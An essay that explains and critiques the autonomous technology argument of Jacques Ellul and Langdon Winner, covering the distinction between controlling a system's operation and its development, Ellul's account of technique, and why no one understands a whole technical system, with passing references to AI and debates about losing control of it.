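# Autonomous Technology: The Argument That Complexity Removes Human Control

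## The argument and its main terms

Autonomous technology is the claim that technical development follows its own requirements and not human purposes. Its proponents accept that people invent, build, buy and repair every machine, but deny that anyone, from the engineer to the head of government, effectively decides where the whole process goes. The claim has had adherents since the early nineteenth century. Winner (1977) studied its history and logic in *Autonomous Technology* and found versions of it in Thomas Carlyle, Nathaniel Hawthorne and Henry Adams, and in the physicist Werner Heisenberg, who thought that technical civilisation had gone "far beyond any control through human forces". Winner regarded some passages of Karl Marx as its first coherent statement.

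Two authors gave the claim its present form. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and lay theologian who taught the history and sociology of institutions at the University of Bordeaux. His best-known book was published in French in 1954 and in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*. Its translator had heard of it through Aldous Huxley, according to The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society*. The book is about technique, Ellul's word for all the methods, in every field, that people choose rationally for their efficiency. Technique includes filing systems and training programmes for athletes as well as machines such as lathes.

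Langdon Winner (born 1944) is an American political theorist who studied at Berkeley during the student protests of the 1960s. He took the idea of autonomous technology directly from Ellul but treated it more cautiously than Ellul did. He says his answer to whether technology is out of control depends on which of several claims is meant.

Artificial intelligence has revived the argument because it combines the two conditions the argument rests on. Developers cannot fully explain how their systems reach their outputs, and companies and states compete to build the next ones. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) reports that academics, AI companies and governments now discuss loss of control at length, often without first defining control.

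### The view that the argument opposes

Ellul and Winner reply to a view so common that most people who hold it have never had to state it. Winner breaks it into three beliefs: that people know best what they have made, that they have firm control over it, and that technology is neutral, so any good or harm comes from how people use it.

The reasoning behind this neutral-tool view is respectable. The maker of a tool can take it apart again, and needed some valid knowledge of how materials behave to build it. The design gives people control, since they devise a tool for a purpose and keep it if it serves that purpose. And if the same tool can serve both good and bad purposes, the purposes must come from the user. Philosophers call this last belief instrumentalism. In *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, Feenberg (2003) illustrates it with the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people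 kill people. Instrumentalism has also guided governments. Feenberg recalls that Japan's Meiji state imported Western technology, believing it could strengthen the country without changing traditional values.

Winner opens his seventh chapter by tracing the belief that people know what they make to Thomas Hobbes and, before him, to Plato. Hobbes held that we can prove things in geometry because we draw the lines and figures ourselves, and in political philosophy because we make the commonwealth. In *Leviathan* he described the state as an artificial man, which its maker could in principle know completely, down to the sovereignty that served as its soul. Plato, in the *Republic*, had modelled certainty on the crafts, so that to know justice thoroughly would be to know it as a physician or a craftsman knows his work. Winner argues that interconnected technical systems also form a Leviathan,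 but that millions of people built it in pieces over many years and none of them planned how the whole behaves.

Ellul mainly disputes the idea that technique is neutral. According to *Ellul and Technique*, a page of the International Jacques Ellul Society, learning to use a particular technique rightly matters little, because each technique makes sense only within the ensemble of techniques. For example, a conscientious official may use a database well, but this doesn't change how the office, its staffing and the rules it applies have all grown up around databases.

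### The five steps

Ellul and Winner develop the argument over several hundred pages each, with many digressions. In its shortest form it runs as follows:

1. Modern technical systems exceed any one person's understanding.
2. Control requires understanding.
3. So no person controls these systems.
4. Institutions cannot make up the lack, because investment and competition bind them too.
5. So technical development follows its own course.

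In this argument, a technical system includes people and rules as well as equipment. Winner uses the word "network" for large systems that join people and apparatus across great distances, such as an airline or an electricity grid. The claim about understanding concerns the whole system and its connections with others, so pointing out that every part has its expert would not refute it.

A critic can accept or reject each step of the argument separately. He or she may grant that nobody understands the whole grid and still deny that control requires understanding. This removes the support for the conclusion about individuals, but not the premise about complexity. The claim about institutions does not depend on complexity. A government might fully understand a weapon and build it only because a rival is building one. Heisenberg made a similar point when he wrote that scientific and technical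 activity strengthened the nations in which it flourished, and that others then had to take it up whatever their traditions. But if institutions can pool the knowledge of many specialists and act on it freely, individual ignorance does little harm and the argument does not establish its conclusion.

The argument also differs from Marx's account of institutions. Marx described the mechanised factory as a monster with workers for its appendages, but he thought that control had passed to the capitalist class and that a revolution could take it back. In Winner's reading, Ellul and the philosopher Herbert Marcuse no longer need the capitalist to explain how the system works. On this view, an elite's position proves only that it has "a comfortable seat for the ride", and any other group in its place would have to follow the same course. This is a stronger claim than the familiar complaint that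 the wrong people are in charge.

The conclusion also has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, nobody steers technical development, and where it ends up is the result of accident or the sum of many small decisions. On the stronger reading, it has a direction, which the requirements of existing systems supply. Ellul holds the stronger reading. He argues that technique is self-augmenting, meaning that each advance prompts further ones without anyone directing the whole. He also thinks that democratic action cannot correct the process, though not everyone who shares his description agrees. *Totalitarian Technics* (2025), a paper on AI note-taking in medicine, contrasts him with Lewis Mumford, an American writer of the same period, who saw a similar machinery of efficiency and control in society but believed that people could still redirect it.

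### Control of operation and control of development

The word "control" covers two abilities, and the argument is hard to assess without separating them. Control of operation is the ability to make an existing system do what one wants, and to stop it. Control of development is the ability to decide which technologies people build, how fast, and for what purpose.

A driver controls a car in the sense of operation, because it turns, speeds up and stops as the driver wishes. But no driver chose a city built for cars, where the shops are miles from the houses and walking is no longer practical. The argument depends on questions such as whether planners, manufacturers or voters chose that city for the drivers, or also went along with what roads and cars already required.

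Winner places most users of modern technology in the driver's position. They can switch on a waste-disposal unit without understanding plumbing, or catch a flight without understanding how airlines are organised. Access to such systems lets people do a great deal, but it gives them almost no influence over how the systems are designed or what they produce.

Chin and colleagues draw a similar distinction about AI. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a person whose machines all obey, but who has no say in what the machines are for, lacks something essential. They add that control exists at different levels, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one, and that one group may have control where another has lost it. Control at a lower level can also exist without control at a higher one. *On Controllability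 of AI* (2020) quotes other writers who say that designers can control single artefacts but that no one can control technology as a whole.

The distinction reveals a gap in the five steps. The claim that control requires understanding is most plausible for operation, since someone who does not know how a plant works will have trouble running it, but the conclusion concerns development. An engineer who runs a power station faultlessly might have no say in whether the country builds another, and a parliament might make that decision even if none of its members could explain how a turbine works. Proof that no one fully understands a system would therefore not show that no one can decide whether to build it. To support that claim, the argument has to rely on investment and competition.

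Chin and colleagues note that some writers reject talk of "loss of control" in AI because, in their view, no one ever had control of development to lose. The autonomy claim does not require that anyone once had control, though. Winner starts from the expectation of control. In his account, people are troubled to hear that something is out of control only if they believed it should be under control, and Western societies have long believed this of their tools.

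### Machines with wills, and technology as the cause of everything

For Winner, the strange life in the machinery is human activity that human minds no longer direct. Critics have sometimes taken the argument to mean that machines have wills. The political theorist George Kateb, in *Utopia and Its Enemies*, scoffed at the idea that machines might develop wills of their own and make servants of their makers. Fiction has encouraged this reading. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops", people live underground, tended by a Machine whose every requirement they obey. Winner treats such stories as symbols.

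In Feenberg's account, technology is autonomous if the next step in its development is not up to people, even though they take part throughout. The word "autonomous" comes from moral and political thought, where it means self-governing, or free of any law imposed from outside. Winner observes that, for technology, the outside law would be human will.

Ellul's prose makes the misunderstanding easy, since he writes that technique "tolerates no judgment from without". Winner partly defends this way of writing, because social scientists write about "society" and "bureaucracy" in much the same way. He also concedes that Ellul sometimes means such sentences almost literally, in keeping with a religious conviction that modern people worship Mammon. One can accept the claim that technology is autonomous without sharing that conviction. In *The Technological System*, Ellul insists that no technology,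 however autonomous, can develop outside a given economic, political and intellectual context.

Autonomous machines are a separate subject. Engineers call a vehicle or a drone autonomous when it can choose how to carry out a task. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) uses the term "automated" instead, because the goals and rules of such machines still come from outside. A society could fill its roads with driverless cars and still fully control how technology develops, and Ellul's claim could have been true in 1954, when there were almost no driverless cars.

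Technological determinism is harder to distinguish from the autonomy claim, because writers use the term to mean that technology develops by its own logic, that it shapes society, or both. Winner defines the strong form by two hypotheses: that the technical base of a society is the fundamental condition affecting all its patterns of life, and that changes in technology are the most important single source of social change. The anthropologist Leslie White accepted both, and pictured culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems above it and philosophies on top. These hypotheses concern what technology does to society, whereas the autonomy claim concerns what governs technology. If a ministry deliberately chose every new invention, and each one transformed work and family life, technology would shape society without being autonomous. If invention instead obeyed laws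 of its own, but religion, climate and law shaped people's lives as much as machines did, technology would be autonomous and both of Winner's hypotheses would be false.

Feenberg uses "determinism" even more narrowly. He sorts theories of technology by whether they say people control its development and whether they treat it as neutral between different ways of life. He uses "determinism" for only one of the four possible combinations.

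| | Development is autonomous | People control development |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is neutral | Determinism: society must adapt to technical progress, which serves universal human needs | Instrumentalism: technology is a tool for whatever ends people choose |
| Technology carries values | Substantivism: adopting technology commits a society to a way of life built on efficiency and power | Critical theory: people can choose between technologies that embody different ways of life |

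*From Essentialism to Constructivism* places Ellul among the substantivists. He rejects both the neutral-tool view's claim that technologies carry no values and its claim that people are free to choose among them. The two rejections need separate support, because someone could agree with him that technologies carry values and still hold, with the critical theorists, that people have this freedom.

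## Ellul's account of technique as a system that develops by its own rules

Ellul thought people lack this freedom because of how they choose their methods. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul (1964) defined technique as only the methods that have "absolute efficiency" for a given stage of development, so the methods that qualify change over time. A steam plough, for example, qualified in 1870 but would not today.

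Ellul distinguished the technical operation, which people have always performed, from the technical phenomenon. A technical operation is any use of a method to reach an end, even splitting a flint. The technical phenomenon starts when people consciously compare methods, by calculation where they can, to find the one best means. A baker who salts dough by habit performs a technical operation, while a food company that tests forty salt levels on tasting panels and writes the best-scoring level into its recipe is an example of the technical phenomenon.

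The sociologist Elwell (2026), in *Technique and Control*, places this idea in the tradition of Max Weber, who sorted human action by its motives: habit, values, emotion and the calculated pursuit of goals. Weber thought that calculation was becoming more common relative to the other three, and that bureaucracies were replacing organisations built on kinship or faith. Ellul went further by treating machines, organisations and the calculating habit of mind as parts of one system.

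Ellul did not think technique had always developed by its own rules. In earlier societies, by his account, techniques covered only a few parts of life, spread slowly from region to region, and left people room to ignore a better tool. He attributed the change in eighteenth-century Europe to five conditions: a long build-up of technical experience, a growing population, an economy both stable and open to change, a social order loose enough to rearrange, and a clear intention to exploit technical possibilities. Four of these are facts about society, so Ellul did not hold that machines explain all of history. He thought that technique had once depended on society and that society had since come to depend on technique.

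### The six characteristics

Other writers had already described modern technique as rational and artificial, and Ellul spent little time on either point. He listed six further characteristics that he thought they had missed.

Automatism of technical choice means that once people have measured the available methods, the results determine which one they use. Ellul compared this to arithmetic, where nobody chooses whether 4 is greater than 3. He argued that when surgeons become able to perform an operation that used to be impossible, nobody really chooses whether medicine should include it. But he thought that capitalism held technique back whenever a firm's profits depended on an older method.

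Ellul attributes self-augmentation to two sources. Workers in every trade look for small improvements, which together matter more than any single inventor. Each improvement also creates technical problems that only more technique can solve. An AI system that writes its successor's code would be a new case of self-augmentation. Ellul stated two laws: technical progress within a civilisation is irreversible, and it grows geometrically because techniques combine with one another. His example was the internal combustion engine, which made the car, the submarine and the aeroplane possible. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, and if people can combine any number at once, each additional technique doubles the possible combinations. But most combinations are useless, so this arithmetic only partly supports his claim of geometric growth.

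Ellul used the term monism to mean that all techniques share the same features and form a single whole, so people cannot keep the good ones and discard the bad. He rejected the view that technology is a neutral tool, which its defenders illustrate with a man who may drive his car to work or run over his neighbour with it. Ellul answered that running over a neighbour is a crime, not a use of the car, and that he was interested in the effects of driving to work. His main example was nuclear energy. He quoted the French politician Jacques Soustelle's remark about the bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary," and called the bomb a temporary but necessary stage on the way to peaceful nuclear power.

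The history of nuclear energy doesn't fit Ellul's account well. Physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, two and a half years before anyone exploded an atomic bomb. Electricity from reactors came after the bomb largely because governments at war made the weapon their political priority.

The necessary linking of techniques is the claim that an advance in one method forces changes in others. Ellul's example was the cotton industry. The flying shuttle of 1733 let weavers work faster, and they ran short of yarn. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny ended the shortage, but spinners then made more yarn than weavers could use, and Edmund Cartwright built a power loom to use it up. Larger machines needed factories, and factories needed new ways to organise labour, raise capital, carry goods and house workers in towns. Linking concerns the order in which one technique makes the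 next necessary, unlike monism, which concerns what techniques have in common.

Ellul described technical universalism as geographical, in that technique spreads to every country, and qualitative, in that it spreads into every activity. It reaches new countries mainly through trade and war, because a country that meets a better-equipped rival has to copy the rival's techniques. One of his examples of its spread into other activities was sport, where exact timing, muscle drills and the pursuit of records reproduce the routines of industrial work. He similarly discussed education, vocational guidance, medicine and entertainment as "human techniques", which adapt people to the conditions that other techniques have produced.

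The last characteristic is autonomy, the claim that no economic, political or moral standard outside technique governs it. Ellul found the idea in Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who timed factory workers and treated the industrial plant as a closed organism with ends of its own. Ellul also used the police as an example. He argued that a force trying to be efficient seeks to escape outside considerations, and that it keeps files on more and more people because the surest way to find the guilty is to watch everyone. Elwell notes that Ellul expected such a force to look less frightening as it improved, since it would no longer need raids or arbitrary arrests. Ellul did make one large exception to autonomy, since engineers still have to work within the laws of physics and biology.

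Ellul's conclusion that technique is autonomous depends on the other five characteristics. Automatism explains why no one decides at each step, and self-augmentation explains why technique keeps developing. Linking and monism explain why people cannot adopt one technique they like without adopting others, and universalism explains why technique reaches every country and activity. If automatism is false, and people who have measured their options still choose freely among them, the rest of the account is much weaker.

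### From one car to a city of cars

A city built for cars is an example of how these characteristics could work together. A family buys a car because the trip to work takes twenty minutes by road and fifty by bus. When enough families do the same, the bus company loses fares and cuts its evening service, which gives the remaining passengers a reason to buy cars. A supermarket chain compares sites and picks the one beside the ring road, where land is cheap and customers can park. Highway engineers count vehicles at a junction, find it over capacity and widen it. People can now live farther out without travelling for longer, and builders put up houses there.

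Every car also depends on other methods, as Ellul's linking predicts. Drivers need licences, insurance, fuel stations and traffic signals, and the police need a way to measure speed and alcohol. Solving the problems cars cause then requires more technique. Car makers fitted catalytic converters to clean up exhaust fumes, but lead in petrol ruins a converter, so refiners had to supply unleaded petrol. Elwell adds that the car industry's innovations spread into materials science, logistics and precision engineering, and that its harmful effects, such as pollution, congestion and sprawl, led to innovations just as its successes did.

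The family, the supermarket and the engineers could each give a good reason for what they did, but none of those reasons concerned what kind of city to live in. This mechanism is real, and it requires no hidden planner or machine with a will. It supports the weaker reading of the autonomy claim, that nobody steers, better than the stronger reading, that the requirements of existing systems fix the direction. The car took twenty minutes only because a government had built the road and charged nothing for its use. If a council charged drivers by the mile and spent the money on buses, it would change the calculation for every family. They would all still choose the quicker or cheaper option, but their choices would produce a different city.

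Ellul would probably answer that the road charge is itself a technique, which relies on cameras, databases and economists. He would be right, but he would also be conceding that people can decide which of several techniques to apply.

### What the two later books added

Ellul returned to the subject in *The Technological System* (1977; English translation 1980). His earlier book had described technique as a whole, and this one used systems theory to explain what kind of whole it was. *Ellul and Technique* reports that he borrowed the idea of a system from Ludwig von Bertalanffy, the biologist who founded general systems theory. In such a system, a change in one element affects the rest, and the elements are more closely tied to each other than to anything outside. Ellul also rearranged his list of technique's characteristics, using autonomy, universality, unity and totalisation to describe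 the technical phenomenon at any given moment, and self-augmentation and automatism to describe its progress.

Computers gave Ellul a reason to use the new word. Railways, telephone networks, airlines, power grids and armies had developed as separate systems, each with its own staff and records. Ellul thought that computers joined them into one system by letting them exchange information quickly enough to adjust to each other. Today a cancelled flight changes hotel bookings, card payments and staff rosters within minutes, often without anyone at one firm speaking to anyone at another.

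The book also gave a clearer account of why technical progress has no final goal. Ellul wrote that each advance comes from the tools, skills and organisations that people already have. *Technique and Control* quotes his description of this as "constraint by an engine placed in the back". Engineers build on what they can already do, and the goal usually comes afterwards.

Ellul's most useful addition was the argument that the technical system lacks feedback. When a room gets too hot, a thermostat turns down the heater, correcting the fault at its source. Ellul claimed that when the technical system does harm, people usually leave the cause running and add another technique to deal with the effects. For example, they treat dirty water downstream of the factory and prescribe sedatives for the strain of work. Citizens could in principle supply the missing correction from outside, but he thought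 they had adapted to the system too much to judge it.

Ellul's claim is too strong as he put it. Governments stopped one form of pollution at its source by removing lead from petrol. But they did so decades after doctors first warned of the danger, and only when refiners had another way to make the fuel burn smoothly, and nobody reduced the number of cars. A more careful version, that correction comes late and usually takes the form of substitution, fits many cases.

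*The Technological Bluff* (1988, English 1990) turned to what people say about technology. Ellul used "bluff" to mean the promise, repeated by experts, advertisers and governments, that technical progress will solve every serious problem, including the ones it has caused. He argued instead that all technical progress involves some loss, that it raises more and greater problems than it solves, that its harmful effects cannot be separated from its good ones, and that it always has effects no one foresaw. He also rejected the hope that new technology would spread power more widely, writing that technique had always gone along with centralisation. The book gives automatism a social explanation that the first one lacked: people accept the next technique without much debate partly because they have heard for years that refusing it is backward.

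Elwell thinks that the two later books mostly repeat Ellul's earlier ideas in more detail, with few new insights. This seems to undervalue the feedback argument. *The Technological Society* said that people could not guide technique, but gave little reason why they would not learn from its failures. The feedback argument gives a reason that historians can check against particular cases.

### Is technique only a name?

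Ellul's argument drew objections before the English translation appeared. In March 1962, participants at a conference on "the technological order" in Santa Barbara, California, sponsored by the Encyclopaedia Britannica, debated an essay in which Ellul had condensed his argument. Robert Watson-Watt, the British radar pioneer, was among those who disagreed with it. Reviewers of the translation objected mostly to its gloom. Elwell quotes the historian Rupert Hall, who complained that Ellul piled up evidence against technique and cited none in its favour, and called Technique his "diabolus ex machina".

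Ellul said that a gloomy account is not necessarily wrong, and he asked critics to check whether his facts were right and whether his conclusions followed. Elwell defends Ellul's emphasis on the harms of technique by arguing that everyone in the 1950s had already heard about the benefits.

A more damaging charge is reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing that acts. "Technique" is a name for methods that millions of people use. Yet in *The Technological System* Ellul wrote that technology "maps its own route" and that we must regard it as an organism. Read literally, such sentences attribute the decisions of particular people to an abstraction, and readers lose sight of who made them.

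Elwell, who admires Ellul, says that Ellul underplays the role of firms and governments. He notes that the wartime need for artillery calculations drove the development of the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. The US Department of Defense later paid for the network that became the internet. Drawing on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, Elwell makes a similar point about the printing press, which spread because printers could use it to make a profit, churches to win converts, and states to produce forms and propaganda. He adds that American corporate elites have blocked or slowed technical developments that threatened their interests, in health care for example. Ellul knew that organisations could help or hinder a technique, but he treated their role as secondary.

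Winner treats talk of living machines as metaphor. On his reading, people talk this way because they have collectively built more than any of them understands, and the image of a living machine helps them picture that gap. This makes the language defensible, but it changes the claim from one about technology to one about people's knowledge. A gap in understanding doesn't show that technical development has a course of its own.

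Ellul defended his account by saying that he worked at the level of society, where, he wrote, individual actions and beliefs have no immediate influence on social, political or economic mechanisms. Economists discuss inflation in the same way without attributing intentions to it. The comparison is fair only if someone can restate each of Ellul's claims about technique in terms of what people do, as economists can for inflation by describing shops that raise their prices.

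Most of the characteristics Ellul attributes to technique can be restated as claims about what people do. Automatism becomes the claim that managers and engineers adopt the method that scores best. Ellul himself explains self-augmentation this way, in a passage about a technician who tries a chemical in a new mixture or organises an army like a factory. Linking becomes a story about weavers who run out of yarn. Autonomy is harder to restate. "Technique rejects moral judgement" has to mean something like "people who raise moral objections inside technical organisations fail to change what those organisations do". That is sometimes true and sometimes false, depending on who can overrule whom and on what happens to a firm or country that holds back while its rivals go ahead. Ellul's general description is not enough to settle such questions.

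### What counts as efficient

Ellul defines technique in terms of efficiency but never says precisely how to measure it. Efficiency is a ratio of results to resources used, so its value depends on which results and resources someone decides to count. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about half the time of an ordinary airliner but burned far more fuel per passenger. When airlines retired it in 2003, they gave up their most efficient aircraft as measured by passengers' time and their least efficient as measured by fuel. Current AI systems raise the same difficulty, since they use enormous amounts of data and electricity to do in seconds what takes a person hours.

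This matters most for automatism. The comparison of 3 with 4 works because both numbers lie on one scale. Real methods differ in speed, cost, safety, noise and pleasantness, so someone has to decide how much each is worth before calculating which method is best. People can have a choice in that decision even if everything after it is automatic.

Ellul could reply that modern organisations make this decision in a predictable way, because they count what they can measure and ignore the rest. He wrote in *The Technological Society* that whatever does not lend itself to mathematical treatment gets excluded, because it cannot be an end for technique. This is plausible for hospitals, schools and firms, and researchers could test it by looking at what they measure. But on this account the outcome results from biased measurement, and people can change what they measure. Cities that once judged streets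 only by how many vehicles they carried can start to count pedestrian deaths.

The claim that people always adopt the most efficient method also risks being circular. If the only evidence that a method was the most efficient is that people adopted it, we learn nothing from the claim. To avoid this, a follower of Ellul would have to choose a measure of efficiency before looking at what people adopted.

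### Whether any evidence could count against it

Critics also complain that no observation could refute Ellul, and his treatment of protest supports their complaint. *Technique and Control* explains that he saw the political activist's rebellion as one more technical activity, which helps people adapt to the society they oppose. Elwell extends the point to environmental and social justice movements, which in his view always propose more regulation, planning and surveillance, and so extend technique. On this account, both obedience and resistance confirm the theory.

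Ellul's statements about freedom conflict. He says of the technical world, at the start of the last chapter of *The Technological Society*, "It is vanity to pretend it can be checked or guided." In his foreword to the American edition, he says he is describing a probable evolution that would become inevitable only if people kept adapting to it without thought. Elwell suggests that criticism of the French original may have prompted this foreword. In it Ellul insists that he is no pessimist and that each person "must seek ways of resisting and transcending technological determinants", and he later developed an ethic of restraint for those who tried. He still declined to propose a solution because he saw "no breach in the system of technical necessity". The New Atlantis argues that calling him a doomsayer is superficial, because his other writings and his religious commitments change how the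 harsh passages read.

The foreword gives the better theory because it describes a tendency that people can resist, which is consistent with occasional refusals. The last chapter describes a law, which a single well-documented refusal would overturn. But a tendency is compatible with any outcome unless someone says how strong it is and what would weaken it, and Ellul did neither. The sociologist John Coleman, whom Elwell quotes, thought the fault was that Ellul gave no account of consent. Coleman argued that institutions need people's cooperation and that people can withdraw it, as they do in revolutions.

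Elwell thinks Ellul's record as a forecaster answers the complaint. He credits Ellul with foreseeing the growth of surveillance, the concentration of the media and the polarisation of American parties. These are respectable successes, but Ellul set no dates or quantities, and other theories of modern society lead to similar forecasts. Weber's theory, for example, would also have led us to expect larger bureaucracies.

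The last chapter contains one set of predictions for a specific year. In 1960 the Paris weekly *l'Express* printed extracts from American and Soviet scientists about life in the year 2000, and Ellul treated them as serious work by people whose qualifications were beyond dispute. The scientists expected routine voyages to the Moon, wholly synthetic food, an end to disease and famine, a world population four times larger but stable, and a ban on natural reproduction. None of this happened, and the population roughly doubled. Ellul mocked the scientists' idea of a good society, but he gave no sign of doubting that their programme would be carried out if it was technically possible. The history of Moon travel is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Astronauts landed there six times between 1969 and 1972, but nobody went back for the rest of the century because governments had lost interest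 in paying for it.

### Autonomy without the essence

The philosopher David Roden tries to save what is sound in Ellul's theory. *In and Out of Control* rejects Ellul's claim that technique is essentially the pursuit of efficiency but keeps his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous.

He thinks Ellul is worth saving because his account of the conditions is naturalistic. Ellul pointed to ordinary causes in particular societies, such as the way techniques combine and spread, which sociologists and historians can investigate. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger also held that modern technology displaces other values, but he attributed this to a change in how human beings relate to Being, which no survey or experiment could detect.

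Roden argues that Ellul's claim that techniques accumulate and combine conflicts with the essence he attributes to technique. For techniques to accumulate and combine, people must be able to copy them from one setting to another. Supermarkets adopted barcodes to speed up their checkouts, and hospitals now print them on patients' wristbands to prevent mistakes with medicines. The technique stayed the same, but its purpose changed, and so did the standard for judging its efficiency. A technique that can be reused like this cannot be defined by its efficiency at one particular task.

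Roden replaces efficiency with repetition. He borrows the idea of iterability from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, who held that a written sign works only because people can repeat it in contexts its first user never imagined. Roden argues that techniques are repeatable in the same way, but only where mechanisms exist to reproduce them. A barcode, for example, needs printers, scanners and a database. This lets him tie each technique to a particular history while still explaining how it spreads.

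The rebuilt theory assumes less than Ellul's, and Roden considers its assumptions weak enough to be plausible. It also avoids the dispute over how to measure efficiency. Technical processes may still drive their own growth and escape control, much as Ellul described, but the theory gives no grounds for saying that they impose a particular set of values. It therefore separates two claims that substantivists such as Ellul usually make together. For example, hospitals, armies and churches could copy the same technique for different purposes, and none of them would control what people did with it next.

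Roden's theory leaves open how strong the pressure to copy is. He explains how a technique can spread to new settings, but an institution could often decline to adopt it. Showing that it could not would require a reason from outside the theory, perhaps what the institution's rivals are doing. Roden's version also makes prediction harder. Ellul thought technical development was heading toward greater efficiency and more central power. If Roden is right, people could lose control of that development and have no such forecast to help them prepare.

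## Why no one understands the whole of a technical system

An institution that copies a technique, freely or under pressure, seldom learns everything about how it works, and the people who later use it usually know even less. Winner describes this ignorance in the first half of his seventh chapter, where he defends the argument's first premise, that no one person can fully understand a modern technical system.

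### Relative ignorance

Winner defines relative ignorance as the amount of available knowledge that a given person, group or organisation does not comprehend. Someone can therefore learn steadily and still become more ignorant in this sense, if total knowledge grows by more than they learn. Winner repeats an estimate that scientific knowledge doubles every ten years. If the estimate is right, a chemist who understands one-thousandth of science at the start of a forty-year career would have to know sixteen times as much by the end to keep that share.

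Specialisation widens the gap between what is known in total and what any one person knows. Technical work advances when people divide a problem into parts and then combine the results. The public gets the finished product, but the knowledge behind each part stays with the specialists who worked on it. Each new specialty adds knowledge that hardly anyone outside it learns. Specialists are as ignorant as anyone else outside their own fields, so a heart surgeon whose car breaks down depends on a mechanic.

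In *The Act of Creation*, the writer Arthur Koestler had already described an educated person who uses the tap, the heating pipes and the light switch every day without understanding the principles behind them. Koestler called this person an "urban barbarian" and blamed a refusal to take an interest. Winner accepts the description but rejects the explanation. He thinks people can learn only a tiny part of how their surroundings work. A curious householder might master central heating in a few weekends, but would still have to learn about the water supply, the power grid, the telephone network and the banks. This difference matters to the argument because better schools might cure a lack of interest but could not remove a limit on how much one person can learn.

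Relative ignorance is a crude measure because it counts all knowledge alike. A biologist who describes a new species of beetle increases everyone else's relative ignorance without making any technical system harder to understand. The premise requires a narrower claim, that the knowledge behind a particular system is more than one person can learn.

### A toaster made from raw materials

In a 1958 essay, the economist Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil. Its cedar, graphite, lacquer, glue and other components come from specialists who never meet. Futility Closet's *The Toaster Project* (2025) discusses the essay alongside Thomas Thwaites's attempt to build an electric toaster from raw materials, which he began in 2009 as a design student at the Royal College of Art in London.

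Thwaites started by buying a toaster for £3.94 from the British retailer Argos and taking it apart. According to The Independent's *How to make a toaster*, he counted 404 parts made from at least 36 materials. Machine Design's *A toast to reverse engineering* gives 157 parts, perhaps because a wire can count as one part or as dozens of copper threads. He then set himself rules. His own toaster had to look and work like the original, he had to start from scratch, and he had to do everything himself.

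Even so, he had to simplify. He cut the materials to five, which Gizmodo's *$5 Homemade Toaster Teaches the Value of Walmart* lists as iron, copper, plastic, nickel and mica. He visited mines around Britain, built a furnace from hairdryers and a chimney pot, and carved a wooden mould for the plastic case. He also smelted iron ore in a microwave oven, a more complicated machine than a toaster. The work took nine months and cost £1,187.54, about 300 times the shop price. The V&A, London's museum of art and design, notes that this covers only his direct spending. In Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites*, he calls the result a "half-baked, handmade pastiche". Gizmodo reports that it worked, while Dezeen's editor, who admired the project, judged it far less functional than the original.

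If Thwaites had needed only a year to learn how to produce each of the 36 materials, he would have spent most of a working life on them before assembling anything. This supports the premise that no one understands everything involved in making a toaster. But a schoolchild can understand how a toaster works, since a current heats a wire and the wire browns the bread, and someone can repair one without knowing how to refine nickel. The claim that nobody understands a system is therefore much more plausible when it covers the suppliers, methods and materials behind the system than when it covers only the principle on which a device runs.

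### Manifest and concealed complexity

A toaster depends on mines, refineries, shipping lines and shops, and each connection between them is somebody's job. Winner calls this web of specialised human work "manifest social complexity". Anyone can see parts of it and meet some of the people in it, but nobody can understand all the connections.

Winner contrasts it with concealed electronic complexity, which arises when computers take over connections that people used to handle face to face or on paper. His examples include banking, travel reservations and factory management. When clerks moved payments between banks by hand, a customer whose money had gone missing could in principle have questioned each of them in turn. Today software moves the payment, and the customer sees a message on a screen. In 1977 Winner thought that computerised accounting might replace money within another decade.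 People still use cash, but he was right about the general change.

The makers of an electronic system may understand workings that are hidden from its users. Programmers can read the code that moves a payment, and a computer can log each step that a busy clerk might not have written down, so an auditor may find an electronic payment easier to trace than a paper one. Electronics therefore strengthens the premise that no one understands the whole system only where the makers cannot follow the connections either, and trained AI models are the clearest candidates.

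Faced with both kinds of complexity, people take it on trust that the main components work, the specialists know what they are doing, and the whole fits together. Winner calls this way of understanding "basically religious rather than scientific". He thinks citizens are worse off than newborn children, who also begin bewildered but gradually make sense of the world.

### How much people think they understand

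While Winner's account suggests that people know they are relying on faith, psychologists have found that people often believe they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure they used. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

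In several versions of the procedure, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain how something works. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Later researchers calculated an effect of 0.49 standard deviations from two of the original studies, which is conventionally considered medium-sized. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. Expertise does not reliably protect against the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite evidence that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own degree subject, but not everyday topics.

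The fall in ratings may not come entirely from people discovering a gap in what they know about a particular device. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion, so some of the fall may reflect a more general loss of confidence. People may also answer a different question from the one the researchers intended. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio. A participant who knows how to operate a device might likewise honestly rate their understanding of it as high. Rozenblit and Keil's training in the use of the scale should have reduced this confusion, but it may not have removed it.

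The experiments also measure a different kind of ignorance from the one Winner describes. Anyone can learn how a zip works in a few minutes, so people's failure to explain one is little evidence of limits on what they can learn. If anything, that failure fits Koestler's account better. But the experiments also help explain why so few people try to learn more, since someone who feels he understands a device has little reason to study it.

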